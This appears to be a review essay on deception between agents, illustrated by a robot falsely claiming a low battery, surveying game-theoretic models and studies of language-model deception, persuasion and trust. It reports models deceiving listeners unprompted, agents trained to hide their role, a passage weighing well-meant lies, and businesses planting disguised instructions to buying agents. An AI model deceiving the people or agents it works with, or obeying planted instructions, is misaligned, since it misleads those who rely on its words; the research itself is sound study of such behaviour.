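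The main test of the defence was a bargaining game with twelve rounds. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers some of it to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver assumes the sender is one of three simple types. Two of them raise a low offer if the receiver refuses it. The third makes offers at random, so the receiver gains nothing by refusing this type and accepts whatever it offers.

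A cleverer sender can exploit this by posing as the random type. It opens with a generous offer, which a bargaining sender would hardly ever make, and follows it with very low ones. The receiver accepts them because it believes the sender is equally likely to make any offer. This sender gives no reasons, but its trick is like that of robot A, which pretends it can't carry its own parcel so that B sees no point in bargaining.

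The defence applies two tests after every round to each type the receiver knows:

- *Is the pattern of offers typical of this type?* The receiver simulates 200 series of offers from the type and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. It then checks whether the real series shrinks by a similar amount. A series that repeats the same low offer shrinks too much to look random.
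- *Are the winnings typical?* The receiver compares its total so far with what it would expect to have won from this type.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out all three types, it refuses every further offer. This refusal hurts both players, and a sender that can predict the receiver will try to avoid it.

In the settings that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender still deceived the receiver by posing as random, but to pass the tests it had to vary its offers and make some better ones. Against a sender willing to settle for little, the best settings doubled the receiver's average winnings from 0.1 to 0.2 a round. Against a greedier sender, most settings left the receiver with less than 0.1, although the sender's winnings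 fell too.

This protection also harms honest senders. When the sender really was random, the receiver's average fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 even with lenient tests. The receiver wrongly condemned such a sender a little under half the time with the most lenient settings and close to always with the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive.

B could use a simple version of the second test. If a robot's battery runs low on one day in ten on average, an honest robot would report a low battery on six or more days out of ten only about once in 7,000 ten-day periods. B could stop helping A if A reports a low battery that often, but an honest robot with a worn-out battery would produce the same record, and B would leave it stranded.

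### Offers that are too good to be true

B needs a history of A's behaviour for that kind of test. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead judge one message at a time in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Players make agreements in private and then reveal their moves at once, so anyone can break a promise without warning.

Their detector, CTRL-D, first works out which moves a message proposes for the sender and for the recipient. It then estimates how well each player would do, using part of CICERO, a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy about as well as strong human players. This gives three numbers:

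- *Bait* is how much the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal if the sender kept its word.
- *Switch* is how much the recipient would lose if it accepted and the sender broke its word.
- *Edge* is how much the sender would gain if the recipient accepted while the sender followed a plan of its own.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of a message to predict whether the message is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from games between people who had marked their own lies as they played.

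| Method | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D, with people correcting the list of proposed moves | 96% | 30% |
| A language model that judges each message directly | 10% | 55% |
| A language model that compares the proposed moves with CICERO's predictions | 15% | 7% |
| An earlier neural network | 26% | 17% |

CTRL-D rarely flags an honest message, but it misses three out of four lies. The 95 per cent figure comes from only twenty flagged messages, nineteen of which were lies. In a second test, on games that included CICERO as a player, people checked the flagged messages against the moves that followed and found 73 per cent to be deceptive. That check can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind. The language model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was small even for its time, so its poor results are weak evidence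 about current models.

The method is better suited to false promises than to false reasons. Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposed moves that it could evaluate. Wongkamjan and colleagues also searched the full collection of 842 lies for false excuses, the category closest to A's story about its battery. They used keywords such as "sorry" and "busy" and found only 27.

The three numbers also measure how tempting a lie would be, not whether the sender is telling one. A robot whose battery really is nearly empty asks B for the same help as A, and may gain as much from it. The one true message that CTRL-D flagged was of this kind. Germany had proposed a plan to Russia and could have profited from betraying it, but kept its word.

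## What do false justifications do to agents that cooperate?

A negotiator can ask for something in return for its help, but robots on the same team often help each other for nothing. If robot A can't deliver its parcel, robot B takes it because they share the goal of getting it delivered. This avoids a lot of haggling, but it also lets a robot get the others to do its work by falsely claiming to need help.

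### Why helpful agents are exposed

In the 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues at Italy's National Research Council studied how an agent that needs help finds another agent willing to give it. Their theory starts from dependence, which Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, define roughly as follows:

Depends(A, B, *a*, p) = Goal(A, p) ∧ ¬CanDo(A, *a*) ∧ CanDo(B, *a*) ∧ (Does(B, *a*) → Eventually(p))

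In words, A has a goal p, A can't perform the action *a*, B can, and p will come about if B does so. B is benevolent towards A if B takes on A's goal whenever it believes that A has it:

Bel(B, Goal(A, p)) → Eventually(Goal(B, p))

This is goal adoption. The "if" part of the formula concerns what B believes about A, so a false belief produces help just as well as a true one. Miceli and Cesta add that B will plausibly act only if it also believes that A can't do the job itself. Robot A creates that belief with its story about the battery. A does have a parcel to deliver, but it doesn't depend on B, because it can deliver the parcel itself.

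In their example, John wants to send an email, but the server is down and he can't restart it. His colleague Carol can. John has three options:

- He can wait for Carol to restart the server for her own reasons.
- He can rely on her benevolence, perhaps because it is her job to help or because she owes him a favour.
- He can offer her something in exchange, such as help with ancient Greek.

The first two options encourage different kinds of dishonesty. Someone who relies on benevolence has a reason to "exaggerate" his dependence and present himself as helpless. Someone who would rather exploit Carol wants to hide his dependence, either to avoid owing her a favour or to look competent. He might tell her that restarting the server is in her own interest and that he is mentioning it only for her sake. Robot A could do the same by telling B that the parcel's route goes past the charger.

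If Carol gives in to John's pleading, she can expect something from him later under the norm of reciprocation, but she can't say when, and he may get away with just showing gratitude.

*Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* takes from Castelfranchi a distinction between three kinds of goal adoption. Each responds to a different false claim.

| Kind of adoption | Why B takes on A's goal | What A could falsely say |
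|---|---|---|
| Terminal, or benevolent | For A's sake, with no advantage to B | "I can't manage this on my own." |
| Instrumental | B gets something out of it, as a farmer does from feeding chickens | "If I stop here, I'll block your route." |
| Cooperative | A and B share the goal | "The team will miss its deadline unless you take this." |

B also has to trust what A says, whatever the kind of adoption. Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Andrew Jones made this point at a 1998 workshop on deception and trust, which *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999) describes. Robots on a team have good reason to trust each other's messages, since a robot that really is running out of power can't wait for the others to investigate.

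### Stealing help in GOLEM

The same group built GOLEM, a simulated world of blocks in which agents can do a job themselves, ask another agent to do it, or help when asked. Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis used it in *Deceiving in GOLEM* (1998) to study "how to strategically pilfer help".

A GOLEM agent's personality has two main parts. The first determines when it delegates. A *lazy* agent hands over any job that another agent can do, while a *delegating-if-needed* agent hands over only what it can't do itself. The second determines when it helps, and has five main types. The last column of this table shows how these types apply to the robots, with A as the lazy agent.

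| Type of helper | When B helps | A lie that could get its help |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-cooperative | Whenever it can | None needed |
| Benevolent | If A can't do the job itself | "My battery is nearly empty." |
| Supplier | If the job doesn't conflict with B's own goals | "You'll still finish on time." |
| Selfish | If the job serves B's own goals | "It will take you past the charger." |
| Non-helper | Never | None works |

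In the running example, A is lazy and B is benevolent. If A were honest, B would refuse, because A can carry the parcel. A instead claims that it can't, and B believes this and takes the parcel. The lie also makes A look like a delegating-if-needed agent, which will help A the next time it asks.

A would gain nothing by telling the battery story to a supplier, which doesn't care whether A could do the job. A would also have no reason to lie to a hyper-cooperative B, because it could get the same help by asking. B's condition for helping gives A a reason to lie about meeting it. A team could remove that reason by having everyone help on request, but then its lazy members would never do any work.

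GOLEM agents can lie about their abilities, personalities, goals and plans. Helpers can use this too. B could avoid the parcel by saying that its rack is full. According to Falcone and Firozabadi, each agent in GOLEM sees parts of the world that others can't, so any deception about the world is possible. They also describe deception that involves no statement:

- *Passive deception* is letting another agent stay ignorant or mistaken. B sees A standing still and assumes that it is out of power, and A doesn't correct it.
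- *Bluffing* is deceiving through behaviour. A drives slowly, as a robot with a low battery would.
- *Accidental deception* happens because agents don't foresee all the effects of what they do. A slows down to save its tyres, and B draws the wrong conclusion.

Agents in GOLEM deceive only to serve some further goal, and only when they are in conflict. The conflict can be as small as A and B both wanting the parcel delivered but disagreeing about who should carry it. Language models may deceive even without a conflict, since Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, found deception among agents with fully aligned goals.

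### How much lying, and how much checking?

B could check the charger's log before it helps. If B always checked, A would never lie, and the checks would be a waste of time. If B never checked, A would lie whenever lying helped it. We can work out how often B checks and how often A lies between these extremes. Economists call this kind of problem an inspection game.

Suppose that a check costs B 1 and that acting on a false request costs B 10. If a proportion *r* of A's requests are false, helping without checking costs B 10*r* on average. B is therefore indifferent between checking and not checking when

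10*r* = 1, or *r* = 0.1.

Suppose also that A truly needs help half the time and always asks when it does. If A lies in a proportion *f* of the other cases, the proportion of its requests that are false is

*r* = 0.5*f* / (0.5 + 0.5*f*) = *f* / (1 + *f*).

This equals 0.1 when *f* is 1/9. So A lies in one ninth of the cases in which it doesn't need help.

Finally, suppose that A gains 4 from a lie that passes and loses 12 from one that B catches. If B checks a proportion *k* of requests, a lie brings A an average of

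4(1 − *k*) − 12*k* = 4 − 16*k*.

This is zero when *k* is 1/4, so B checks a quarter of requests. Neither robot can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If A lied more often, B would do best to check every request, and if B checked less often, A would do best to lie every time.

Over 180 days, A would ask for help 100 times and lie in 10 of those requests. B would check 25 requests and catch 2.5 lies on average. It would lose 25 to checking and 75 to the lies it missed, for a total of 100, the same as if it had checked every request. A would gain 30 from the lies that passed and lose 30 from the ones B caught, so lying would bring A no net gain on average but would still harm B.

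The next table shows how the balance moves if one thing changes.

| Change | False requests | A lies when it needs no help | B checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 time in 9 | 25% |
| A check costs 0.5 | 5% | 1 time in 19 | 25% |
| Being caught costs A 36 | 10% | 1 time in 9 | 10% |
| A check misses half of all lies | 20% | 1 time in 4 | 50% |

Making checks less burdensome for B reduces lying, but increasing A's penalty doesn't. When the penalty rises, B checks less, until lying is worthwhile for A again. The amount of lying depends only on how much B loses from each check and each undetected lie, and on how often A really needs help, because these determine when B stops checking. A heavier penalty doesn't reduce B's total loss either. Over 180 days, B would make only 10 checks, but nine lies would pass, and its loss would still be 100.

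B would do much better if it could commit to a rate of checking in advance. If A knew that B would check 26 per cent of requests whatever happened, A would lose 0.16 on average by lying and would stop. B would then receive only the 90 honest requests and spend about 23 on checks. A heavier penalty would help B in this case, because B could deter A with fewer checks. But once A stops lying, every check is wasted, and B will be tempted to skip it. The team's designer could prevent this by building random checks into B's software that B can't turn off.

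These results depend on several assumptions:

- *Genuine help is valuable enough.* Nine requests in ten are genuine, and B loses an average of 1 per request to checks or lies. Helping with a genuine need must therefore be worth at least 10/9 to B, slightly more than a check costs. Otherwise B should ignore all requests. With checks that miss half of all lies, genuine help must be worth at least 2.5.
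- *A doesn't need help too often.* If A truly needed help more than 90 per cent of the time, fewer than 10 per cent of its requests would be false even if it lied on every other occasion. B would never check, and A would always lie.
- *A cares only about itself.* A lie that passes gains A 4 and costs B 10. If A gave B's losses more than 40 per cent of the weight it gives its own, it would never lie.
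- *Neither robot learns from the past.* Both know all the figures and treat each request as if it were the first.

The third assumption is the hardest to accept for a team, since we would expect its members to give each other's losses at least that much weight. But it can hold if the designer rewards each robot only for its own deliveries, because the other robots' losses then don't affect its reward.

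As for the last assumption, a robot with a memory could check some colleagues less than others. *Adapting to agents' personalities in negotiation* describes agents that estimate how cooperative and reliable others are, and consider who depends on whom before acting. That should help B deal with a robot that breaks its promises, but it helps less with A, which may keep every promise it makes.

B also has to trust the charger's log. At the 1998 workshop, Ganzaroli, Lee and Firozabadi raised this problem for trade between companies. As Falcone and Firozabadi report the argument, every control needs a higher one to check that it works, until the parties reach something they trust or a risk too small to matter. So checking can reduce how much trust a team needs, but it can't remove the need for trust.

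### Dishonesty in a society of agents

In a larger population, agents may copy whoever is doing well without calculating anything. Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, used a replicator model to study how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in societies of agents, treating deception as a separate strategy from lying. In a replicator model, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and dies out if it earns less.

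The study compared a society of self-interested agents, who try to earn as much as they can, with a society of competitive agents, who try to earn more than the others. Truth-telling was not stable once agents could lie. Letting listeners interrogate speakers encouraged truth-telling among self-interested agents but not among competitive ones. Competitive agents switched from bullshit to the truth, but only temporarily. Deception became dominant only in the competitive society.

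The inspection game suggests why competition makes matters worse. A competitive A counts B's losses as its own gains. A lie that passes is then worth 14 to A (its own 4 plus B's 10). If B catches the lie, A loses 11 instead of 12, because B loses 1 by checking. To make A indifferent between lying and telling the truth, B would have to check 56 per cent of requests instead of 25. A warehouse that ranks its robots against each other may therefore be encouraging them to lie, even if they all work for the same company.

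Copying also affects the balance between lying and checking in a population. When few robots check, liars do well and others copy them. Checking then becomes worthwhile and spreads, so liars do worse and their numbers fall. Once lies are rare, robots that don't check do better, and the cycle starts again. In the standard replicator equations, a population of requesters and a population of helpers would cycle around the figures of one ninth and one quarter without settling there. An observer who found few lies in such a society might therefore only be seeing a low point in the cycle.

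### Learning to pass for a teammate

So far, B has known who its teammates are. In party games such as Werewolf and Avalon, players have secret roles and have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* presented DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon by working out from the players' actions who could have which role.

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) focuses more on agents that hide their role. In its game, one side tries to rescue a general and another tries to kill him. The agents learn to play by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and repeat those that earn a reward. The deceivers also use Bayesian belief manipulation. Each deceiver predicts what the others will conclude about its role from its actions, and gets an extra reward for actions that lead them to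 the wrong conclusion. The method deceived other agents and improved the deceiver's results.

Suppose robot A secretly works for a rival firm, and B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of this. B expects a teammate to help 80 per cent of the time when asked, and a rival 40 per cent. Bayes's rule then gives the following results.

| What A does when B asks for help | B's belief that A is a teammate |
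|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Refuses once | 25% |
| Helps once | 67% |
| Helps twice | 80% |
| Helps three times | 89% |

An ordinary rival would often refuse to help, because it has its own work to do. A rival, A, that had learned to manipulate beliefs would help three times and then falsely say that its battery was nearly empty, which B would by then be inclined to believe. In GOLEM's terms, A's earlier help was a bluff that put it in a position to lie.

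The trick depends on B being wrong about how rivals behave. If B knew that this sort of rival helps as often as a teammate does, its belief would stay at 50 per cent. B could then look for actions that a rival would lose too much by imitating. Carrying three light parcels to gain B's confidence takes little effort, but giving up a whole day's work would probably be a large sacrifice. Until it strikes, the rival does help the team by carrying its parcels.

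This experiment shows that a learning agent can deceive others about which side it is on without anyone writing its lies for it. The researchers rewarded the agents for deceiving, so the experiment doesn't show that agents start deceiving of their own accord.

### Should teammates deceive each other for good reasons?

Some dishonesty might be good for a team. Castelfranchi, in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, argues that we will have deceptive machines, including in teams of robots, even where nobody means any harm. A database that holds secrets may have to give an unauthorised user a false answer, or "cover story". A personal assistant might mislead its owner to protect the owner's interests against a short-term preference. Doctors already say little about a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging the patient, and he asks whether software that gives such advice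 will do the same.

The first of these examples carries over most easily to the robots. Suppose that A has to collect a confidential medical sample at once and mustn't tell anyone. If A asks B to take its parcel and refuses to explain, B will know that something unusual is happening. So A falsely says that its battery is nearly empty. B takes the parcel, the sample arrives on time, and the secret is safe. B might well approve if it found out. This isn't strictly benevolent deception as Bonnet and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the deception to benefit the listener, and taking the extra parcel may not benefit B.

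B hears the same words whatever A's motive. As before, B starts with a 0.3 probability that a robot's battery is low, and helps only if a message raises this above 0.6. Suppose B works with ten robots that it can't tell apart. All of them report a low battery when they have one, but some also say "low" whenever their batteries are fine, because they believe this helps the team.

| Robots that tell well-meant lies | B's belief after hearing "low" | What B does |
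|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Helps |
| One | 0.81 | Helps |
| Two | 0.68 | Helps |
| Three | 0.59 | Ignores the request |

The first two robots to lie seem to do no harm, because B goes on helping. After the third, B stops helping all ten, including any whose battery really is about to run out. This can happen even if each robot's behavior looked reasonable on its own. If B could tell the robots apart, it could distrust only the liars, but robots that run the same software will probably all tell the same lies.

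We can be more exact about what B loses. At the 1998 workshop, Robert Demolombe distinguished four things that B might trust A to be, which Falcone and Firozabadi set out in symbols. For the battery they come to this:

- *Sincere*: if A says that its battery is low, A believes it.
- *Credible*: if A believes that its battery is low, it is low.
- *Cooperative*: if A believes that its battery is low, A says so.
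- *Vigilant*: if A's battery is low, A believes that it is.

The first two together let B conclude from a message that the battery is low, and the last two let B conclude from silence that it isn't. Well-meant lies destroy only B's trust in A's sincerity, so B can still learn from A's silence that all is well, but it can no longer rely on A's calls for help, which matter more to a team.

A doesn't need to lie if it asks for help only when that is good for the team. A defender of such lies could fairly say that B should then help whether the reason is the battery or a medical sample. The robots could therefore agree on a message that means "please take this, I have a good reason" and use it for both low batteries and secret errands. B couldn't tell which it was, and neither robot would have said anything false. This wouldn't work if they used the message only for secrets, since it would then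 give the secret away.

The agreed message does require B to trust A's judgement, which may be poor. Suppose A wants B to take its parcel so that A is free for an urgent order, and B knows that the customer has just cancelled that order. If A gives its real reason, B can tell A about the cancellation, but if A falsely blames its battery, B takes the parcel and A sets off to collect the cancelled order.

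## Do agents built on language models behave as the formal work predicts?

The formal models predict that speakers will give false reasons when these serve their goals, that the listener's attitude to the speaker will decide whether a lie works, and that questioning will expose some lies. But language models have no programmed list of beliefs or threshold for trust, so agents built on them might behave quite differently.

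### Measuring deception by its effect on the listener

Most of the earlier definitions of lying depend on what the speaker believes, which is hard to establish for a language model. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, looked at the listener instead. In their example, Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features, and Luca decides whether to go and see it. Sam has deceived Luca if Luca would have done better by never talking to Sam. The amount of deception is Luca's regret:

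regret = Luca's expected reward without hearing Sam − Luca's expected reward after hearing Sam

"Reward" can mean how well Luca's decision turns out, how accurate Luca's beliefs are, or a mixture of the two.

With the payoffs used earlier, taking the parcel is worth 0.4 to B, and leaving it is worth 1 if A's battery is fine. If A's lie gets B to take a parcel it would have left, B's regret is 0.6. If B believes the lie but leaves the parcel anyway, its regret is zero, though its beliefs are less accurate. The definition also counts a misleading truth or an honest mistake as deception if it does the same damage, so if A's gauge were broken, A could deceive B while saying what it believed.

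In a user study, 50 people rated how deceptive speakers were. The mixed measure correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for house sales, 0.48 for small talk between colleagues and 0.37 for advice on nutrition. For house sales, the measure based only on beliefs did nearly as well (0.67), and the one based only on decisions did much worse (0.34). The mixed measure had an advantage because the researchers used regression to fit it to people's ratings. Still, people seem to judge deception more by what happens to the listener's beliefs than by what the listener loses.

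### Do speakers deceive when it helps them?

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, applied this approach to conversations between language models. One model played a speaker that knew the facts and had a goal, and another played a listener with no instruction to be suspicious. There were four tasks:

- A seller tries to get a buyer to come to a house showing.
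- A nutritionist tries to get a patient to live more healthily.
- A charity worker asks for a donation.
- Two agents bargain over a set of items ("Deal or No Deal").

In the first three, the speaker wants the listener to do something, so a falsehood is usually a false reason to act. But the researchers measured what the listener came to believe, not whether it acted.

Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. Suppose A's battery is full, B starts with a 0.3 probability that it is nearly empty, and one message from A raises this to 0.8. The misalignment is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In the experiments, a language model estimated the listener's beliefs, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Across 60 conversations, the scores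 correlated with human ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, more strongly than the four other measures they tried.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26 per cent of their messages without being told to, and that telling them to deceive raised deceptiveness by as much as 31 per cent. They also report a rate of 43 per cent for models trained with human feedback, the usual way to make a model helpful and safe. The 26 and 43 per cent don't seem to be on the same scale, so the difference between them doesn't show that this training makes models more deceptive. The 26 per cent matches the average share of messages that a judging model flagged as deceptive. On belief misalignment, the six models with such training average 0.41 over the four tasks, and the two without it average 0.43.

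The effect of the training depends on the task. The table gives belief misalignment for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, before and after the training.

| Task | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

These results partly match the formal work's predictions. A nutritionist can usually persuade a patient with the truth, but the truth about a small house with no garage doesn't help the seller, and the trained models misled the listener more when selling the house. The bargaining task fits less well, because the agents' interests conflict there too, but the scores didn't rise. Abdulhai and colleagues think most of the models were simply bad at bargaining.

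They also tried to reduce the deception by using reinforcement learning to penalise the smaller Llama model for belief misalignment over whole conversations about the house. The best version had a misalignment score of 0.11, against 0.49 for the ordinary trained model, a reduction of 77.6 per cent. Its success at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which they don't regard as a significant loss. I expect a seller to lose some sales by being honest. Telling models to be truthful was less reliable. Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.33 with this instruction and 0.48 without it, but the larger Llama model scored 0.75 with it and 0.67 without.

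These models were already old by 2026. *DecepEval* (2026) tests nine frontier models on 1,532 cases from 28 professional settings. Each case has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The additions increased deception in every model, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. This comparison is better evidence for the prediction than one between nutritionists and house sellers, because the task stays the same and only the reason to deceive changes.

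### Can one model talk another out of the truth?

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had one model try to convince another of a false fact, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. This is harder than robot A's task, because these listeners had often learned the true answer in training, whereas B knows nothing about the subject of A's lie.

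GPT-4o and three small open models took turns as speaker and listener. When speakers chose their own arguments, even the best struggled to reach a 50% success rate, and GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade. Speakers did better when the researchers told them to use a particular technique from the psychology of persuasion, though no technique was best for every listener and subject. Training the three small models to choose a technique for each case also helped.

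The listeners were less likely to give the false answer when the researchers reworded the question. Van Ditmarsch's revising listener, by contrast, would give up its old belief however anyone phrased the question. Some of the language-model listeners may have accepted a sentence without changing what they believed about the underlying fact.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied only the speakers' identity. They gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. These participants belonged to the model's own group or to another. The groups were AI and human, different families of model, or just "blue" and "green". In some trials, an extra participant, called an ally, gave the right answer.

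The table shows how often models switched from the answer they gave alone to the wrong one, averaged over the three kinds of group. With no groups and no ally, they switched 13.3 per cent of the time.

| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

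So the listener's attitude to the speaker does matter, but it differs from trust in the formal models, which reflects how likely the speaker is to be right or honest. A speaker's colour is no evidence of either, yet the colours produced the largest drop of all, to 4.2 per cent when the wrong answer came from the other colour. A correct answer from an outsider even made models more likely to side with their own mistaken group.

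Models followed wrong answers from humans about as often as those from unlabelled participants, unlike wrong answers from other outsiders. Describing the other participants as safety-aligned changed how often models followed wrong answers, but didn't remove the models' preference for their own group. Asking models to reason before answering halved the rate for unlabelled participants, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the group effects.

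### Do listeners act on false reasons?

A model may accept a false claim in a quiz but be more careful when it has to spend money. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft that tests this directly. Buying agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and selling agents acted for the businesses. Some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about their competitors. Others used text disguised as instructions to the buying agent, which is more an attempt to bypass its judgement than a reason to buy.

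The stronger models mostly resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well, though the disguised instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid the dishonest businesses more, and the disguised instructions often led them to send those businesses all their payments.

A bigger problem, unrelated to honesty, was that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time in tests with three proposals. The listener in Bonnet and colleagues' logic compares what could happen under each of its options. These buyers often made no comparison, so a business with a good offer could lose to one that replied faster.

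*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, and found that false reasons were still a problem. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer, gave them advice that was either helpful or meant to mislead them.

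Without advice, the models solved 67 to 74 per cent of the tasks on average. The next table shows how advice changed these rates, in percentage points. The "warning" was a message to the agent that the advice might be manipulative and should be followed only if the agent agreed with it. The "harness" is a program that determines when to take the advice.

| | No protection | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
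| Harmful advice | −41 | −23 | −4 |
| Helpful advice | +20 | +4 | +3 |

The difference from the marketplace probably arises because the dishonest businesses used fixed descriptions, while Robinson and colleagues' adviser knew the right answer and wrote new advice for each decision. But the study had only 24 tasks, and results varied a lot between them. Harmful advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 75 points on the websites and only 10 on the code.

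The language models could tell helpful advice from harmful advice, but they often followed the harmful advice when they weren't asked to evaluate it. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave harmful advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. In the formal work, a listener that fails to act on a belief usually has a competing reason, whereas the language models seem not to have judged the advice at all until asked. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training models to satisfy users has made them too trusting.

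The harness forces the agent to make that judgement. One copy of the model works out what it would do without advice. Another copy, which doesn't see the adviser's words, rates the advised action. The program uses this rating, *v*, to update its trust in the adviser by a version of Bayes's rule. Trust starts at 0.5, and with the settings in the experiments, the first piece of advice changes it to

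0.5 + *v*²/4 if *v* is positive, or 0.5 − *v*²/4 if *v* is negative.

If the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only if its trust is higher than its estimate of its own ability. If robot B thinks it makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time, A's first piece of advice would need a rating of about 0.9 for B to follow it. Helpful advice in the experiments got an average rating of 0.54, which would raise trust only to 0.57. This partly explains why the harness loses most of the benefit of good advice. Sceptical listeners in the formal models also lose this benefit in exchange for safety.

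### Does a speaker's record matter?

In the formal models, a listener can learn from experience whom to trust, and language models can do this too. In a test reported in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to pick the most reliable of four peers from a record of past answers, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On one set of questions, most models were right over 90 per cent of the time. On a harder set, frontier models stayed above 85 per cent, but small models scored only 40 to 52.5 per cent.

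In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) looked at whether agents use what they learn. Four agents had to escape from a room, and each knew the answer to one puzzle. An agent could pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password made from all four answers. A volunteer who gave a wrong password died, and if nobody volunteered, an agent chosen at random died. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that set when it would be wrong. Chen measured trust by how much less the models checked than copies with no memory of earlier games.

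| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a partner that is always right | After one error in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable partner much less. After an early error, most of them kept checking more than they did with a perfect partner, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models went on checking everyone. The Claude models also reacted more strongly to two errors in a row than to two errors several games apart.

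Constant checking was a poor strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did worst in every condition, and 99 per cent of its deaths in the games with an unreliable partner happened because nobody volunteered. The inspection game between the robots also suggested that checking everything wastes effort. But Chen's scripted partner only makes mistakes, whereas a liar would choose when to be wrong, perhaps after a long spell of honesty, like the rival robot that helped three times first.

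*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes repeated negotiations in which one participant secretly works against the rest. The agents accurately judged who could be trusted, but without guidance on how to use those judgements, they did not do significantly better than agents that ignored trust. This looks like the same gap that Robinson and colleagues found between judging advice and acting on the judgement.

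### Are human listeners different?

People also struggle to tell which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In earlier conversations, the model had always been right for some groups and always wrong for others. The figures show how often it then persuaded people.

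| | Model with a record of being right | Model with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two models when people got no feedback. People adjusted their trust sensibly only when they found out the truth. Robot B usually gets no such feedback, because it takes the parcel and never learns the true state of A's battery.

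The questions in this experiment had correct answers, so it concerns false claims of fact, not false reasons to act. It also doesn't show how artificial listeners behave. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's beliefs after each message in a debate with a language model. About half hardly changed their beliefs. The rest changed their minds a good deal early on, then drifted partway back to their original views.

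Language models playing the part of human listeners did not reproduce these patterns. A judging model gave them about 64 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people. A program that kept an explicit network of beliefs, updated it by Bayes's rule, and used a language model to handle the wording scored 81. The judge was itself a language model, so I wouldn't put too much weight on the exact scores.

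### Does questioning expose lies?

In some settings, questioning a model can prove that it has lied. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had a model play 20 Questions as the player who secretly picks an object for the other to identify. They split the conversation into parallel branches and questioned the model in each. If it denied its chosen object in every branch, it had contradicted itself. Changing how the prompt described the situation was enough to produce such lies.

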